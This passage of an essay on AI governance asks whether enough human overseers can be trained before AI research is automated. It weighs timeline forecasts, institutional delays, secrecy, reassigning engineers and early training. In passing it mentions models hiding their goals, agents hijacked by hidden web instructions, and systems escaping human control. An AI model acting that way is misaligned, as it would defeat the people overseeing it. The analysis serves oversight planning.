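The period has no clear starting date and may already have begun. By August 2026, the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues had beaten experienced researchers' ideas on faults that benchmarks can measure. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from under 1% in February. If the period began in August 2026 and lasts a year, it will end in August 2027, but someone who started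 the 21-month path in August 2026 would not finish until May 2028.

### How long the period might last

Some researchers and forecasters expect a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which people and AIs will do most of the alignment work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), links this estimate to a "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which holds that alignment research is slow mainly because intelligence is scarce. On this view, as AI became more capable, it would do more alignment research and create more risk, so most of the research would happen near the end.

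The period could be short because AI would speed up AI research too. Better AI finds better ways to train AI, and the AI trained that way finds still better ones, even if the company gets no more chips. Suppose that human researchers working alone would need five years to get from the first useful research agents to systems nobody can oversee. The same work would take a year if AI made it five times as fast, and six months if AI made it ten times as fast.

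Measured speed-ups are smaller so far. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. At a steady factor of two, the five years would shrink to 30 months, enough for a 21-month apprenticeship if recruitment were quick. But if the factor started at two and doubled every six months, they would shrink to 15 months, or to about ten if it doubled every three months. The length of the period therefore depends more on whether the speed-up compounds than on how fast research is today.

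Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down (Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He is far from sure about the timing. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he notes OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and writes that it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away.

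Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to make so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. He argues partly that AI companies care much more about whether a training method works than why it works. Agents can therefore make progress by trying many ideas and scoring the results, as they have done in mathematics. Nobody has such a score for the overall safety assessment, so if Patel is right, people might have to make the hardest judgements before AI can help much with them.

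Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop can run for long on a fixed supply of chips and data. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years such a loop would compress about ten years of progress into six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance of the loop above 50% and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

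The table shows what these forecasts would leave for training that began in December 2026.

| Forecast | Time left for training |
|---|---|
| Christiano: one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Less than a year in that case |
| OpenAI: AI might be able to fully automate AI research by about March 2028 | About 15 months before full automation |
| Kokotajlo: AI research slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027 | About a year or less before full automation |
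| Patel: AI equal to the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps in 2027 | About three years, or a year or less in the fast case |
| Erdil: median of 2040 for full automation, with a 10–20% chance of a runaway loop within three years | More than 13 years at the median, less than three in the fast case |

If recruitment starts in December 2026 and takes three months, and training takes another 21, the trainees will be ready in December 2028. That is soon enough on Erdil's median forecast and Patel's slower one, but too late on the others, unless people can keep overseeing research for some time after it is fully automated. They might be able to, because the forecasts are about what AI can do, and people can sometimes judge work they couldn't have produced. An organisation that waited for clearer evidence before training anyone would have less time than the table shows.

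### What new overseers need from an institution

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* rejects the big version of the case for automation. It argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold this research back more than a lack of intelligence does. If that is right, AI could still become too capable to oversee within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, but people and AIs would do much less alignment work in that time than the big version suggests.

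Institutional delays can limit how much fast agents speed up research. Suppose that an alignment project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend six of them on experiments and writing, and four waiting for computing power, access to a model and a decision about the results. Agents that do the research twenty times as fast cut the six weeks to about two days, but the project still takes 4.3 weeks. In nine months, a team could then finish nine projects in a row, compared with almost four before. Even if the agents did the research instantly, the team would finish fewer than ten. If the agents were twenty times as fast and the institution also halved the waiting time, the team could finish nearly 17.

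Institutions would also need managers for the new overseers. With one manager for every eight people, the 80 overseers in the earlier example would need ten managers, and 1,280 overseers would need 160, not counting anyone to manage the managers. Many of these managers would have to come from the senior researchers who are already too few to supervise newcomers.

Overseers also need computing power to rerun experiments and question agents. According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. If 80 overseers each used $7,000 worth a day, this would cost $560,000 a day, or $140 million over 250 working days. A leading company could pay that, but it could also use the same chips to train its next model or serve customers.

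The hardest thing to provide may be the authority to stop work. Suppose each overseer wrongly halts a project once every two years. A company with 80 overseers would have 40 mistaken halts a year, and one with 1,280 would have 640, more than two every working day. Managers would soon want a second person to confirm each halt. That would prevent many mistakes but delay justified halts, and a newcomer might hesitate to ask a senior colleague for confirmation. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. If he is right, additional overseers might find more problems that the company then fails to act on.

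These obstacles are smaller for an organisation that already has most of what it needs. Chen and colleagues did their study during the Anthropic Fellows Program, where a small team could direct more than 1,600 attempts because Anthropic already had the models, computing power and experienced staff to support it. Anthropic could probably offer the same support to another group of fellows fairly quickly. A university or government starting from nothing would have to acquire all of it during the critical period. Agents might do some of this work, such as preparing course material or scheduling experiments, but they can't decide who has the right to halt a training run.

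### Whether companies would assign enough people

Plans for automated alignment research usually assume that companies will use their best agents for alignment. One critic doubts this because companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. If companies should put most of their human-level AIs on alignment, it is hard to see why they shouldn't do the same with their human researchers now. Some companies say they have to advance capabilities to stay competitive. The critic expects the first company to build human-level AI to have a rival only a few months behind, and so to give the same reason then.

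A company could answer that present AI isn't dangerous enough to justify the change, but human-level AI would be. The critic would find this easier to believe if companies were less reckless today. Also, as of late 2025, no company had committed to moving a specific share of its AI labour to alignment and other protective work when AI reached that level.

Others reply that the share of resources spent on alignment may not have to rise. If a company always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, more capable AI will make that 5% more productive as the problem becomes harder. Alignment research might even progress faster than capabilities research, because it seems to depend more on labour and less on chips, and some of the theory needs none. It might also have a lasting solution, while capabilities research can go on indefinitely.

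But some safety work needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic researchers once estimated that finding every concept one of their models represents internally (its "features") would take much more computing power than training the model did.

Companies also have commercial reasons to work on alignment, since customers want agents that can't be hijacked by hidden instructions on a web page. But a company that funded only the alignment work its customers noticed would neglect faults that hadn't yet hurt its business, such as a model's ability to hide its goals.

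The replies about a constant share are reasonable for AI labour but not for people. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on alignment, and that agents multiply everyone's output by ten. The alignment team now produces as much as 500 researchers used to, but still has only 50 people to judge the results. To keep the load per person the same, the company would need 500 people in alignment, half of its research staff. A constant share could therefore let alignment research keep pace with capabilities and still leave a severe shortage of overseers.

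### Secrecy

Christiano also told Patel that security at leading AI companies is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. Better security would make it easier to delay a release but harder to bring in new overseers.

For example, suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking something vital in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 100 such people and 63% with 1,000. A company would therefore have good reason to hesitate before admitting hundreds of recruits in the middle of a race.

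Most recruits wouldn't need access to everything. Reviewers could read experiment reports on a closed system without seeing the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. But people who make the overall safety assessment may need to know how developers trained the model and what went wrong in the process. That information is among a company's most valuable secrets, so these overseers, who would have the most difficult job, would be the hardest to bring in late. *AI 2040: Plan A* would largely avoid this problem by having companies publish such information.

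### Reassigning engineers

A company in a hurry could reassign its own capabilities researchers to oversight. They already have access, computing accounts and managers, so recruitment (*R*) would take almost no time. Moving them would also disrupt capabilities work less as agents took over more of the coding.

If the company above moved 200 of its 950 capabilities researchers to alignment, it would have 250 people working there. If agents still produced as much alignment research as 500 people used to, each person would have to judge the output of about two researchers instead of ten. Many engineers would already know how to check an experiment, and MATS found that companies fill many production safety jobs through such transfers.

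This is the best case for late training, but it mainly covers the review of experiments. An engineer who has spent five years making training more efficient may never have thought about how a model might deceive its evaluators. Colleagues from the same teams may also share assumptions about the models they helped to build, which would make it harder for them to find each other's mistakes. The company would also have to accept slower progress on capabilities while its rivals caught up. If it isn't willing to do that today, it would have to change its priorities during the emergency as well as reassign its staff.

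### Slowing down

Companies could also lengthen the critical period by holding back capabilities, as Carlsmith recommends. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he also asks whether developers can do enough alignment research once they have automated it safely. They could try to extend the range of capabilities they can handle safely, or they could slow the advance of the most capable systems.

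The time gained for training depends on the size of the slowdown. In the earlier example, AI that makes research ten times as fast leaves six months for training. Halving that speed would add six months, which might be enough to retrain engineers. Slowing research to twice its original speed would add two years and make a full apprenticeship possible. A three-month pause would be too short for almost any newcomer to become a reliable judge of research, but it would help people who had nearly finished training.

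Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Part of Christiano's reasoning is that a company whose secrets had been stolen during an intelligence explosion could no longer slow down, even if it saw its models going wrong. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. An organisation that counts on a slowdown to give it time to train overseers is therefore relying on a decision that experts dispute and that it may not control.

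### Training people beforehand

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by training people before the critical period. Eli Tyre made an early version of this argument in a 2021 post about preparing for "final crunch time". Tyre expected most alignment work to happen in the last few years before transformative AI, when researchers can see what the systems are like, and argued for spending the intervening years preparing whoever would do that work rather than waiting.

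Early research can also help later agents. They can build on partly developed ideas, and researchers who have thought hard about a problem can give them better instructions. Those researchers gain experience even if their own projects never become practical.

The main risk is that people will learn skills that AI soon automates. Africa lists five properties that determine how soon AI can automate a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. By these criteria, running experiments to a fixed specification is a poor skill to teach, and combining evidence from several fields to decide how far to trust a model is a much safer one. Africa also tentatively estimates that AI will automate well-scoped mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months after experimental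 machine learning, so people trained in theory may stay useful a little longer.

No choice of subjects is completely safe. Africa mentions one person's suggestion that people might no longer have better judgement than AI by the end of 2026, though he calls it highly speculative.

As a rough calculation, suppose that training one overseer costs $300,000, so that training 200 costs $60 million. Suppose also that the chance of the critical period being too short for late training is 15%, the middle of Erdil's range, and that the skills taught early have a 50% chance of still being the right ones. Early training then has a 7.5% chance of supplying competent overseers when late training could not, and it is worth the money if having 200 of them in time is worth at least $800 million. If the chance of a short period is instead Christiano's one in three, the threshold falls to $360 million. Both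 thresholds seem low for decisions about systems that might escape human control, provided that the overseers would improve those decisions and the company would listen to them. The $60 million is less than half of the yearly bill for agents in the earlier example.

Losing the teachers' time may be a more serious problem than the money. If 100 experienced researchers spent a quarter of their time teaching for 21 months, the field would lose about 44 researcher-years of other work. If full automation came around 2040, as in Erdil's median forecast, many trainees would have moved to other careers before anyone needed them as overseers.

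An organisation could reduce both risks by teaching lasting skills early and waiting to train people on the particular agents they will oversee until those agents arrive. Suppose the first 15 of the 21 months cover statistics, experimental design, theories of how training shapes a model and practice at finding flaws in arguments, and the last six cover the agents themselves. People who had completed the first part could be ready six months after the agents arrived, in time for the later decisions of a nine-month critical period. Anyone who began the full course when the agents arrived would still have a year of training left at the end of that period.

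Many of the fellowship graduates whom the field's technical organisations seem unlikely to hire are candidates for such a reserve. An organisation could teach some of them the lasting skills, pay them to review unfamiliar research for a few weeks each year, and complete their security checks in advance. It could also use these exercises to test whether its managers can absorb new people and whether anyone stops work when a reservist tells them to.
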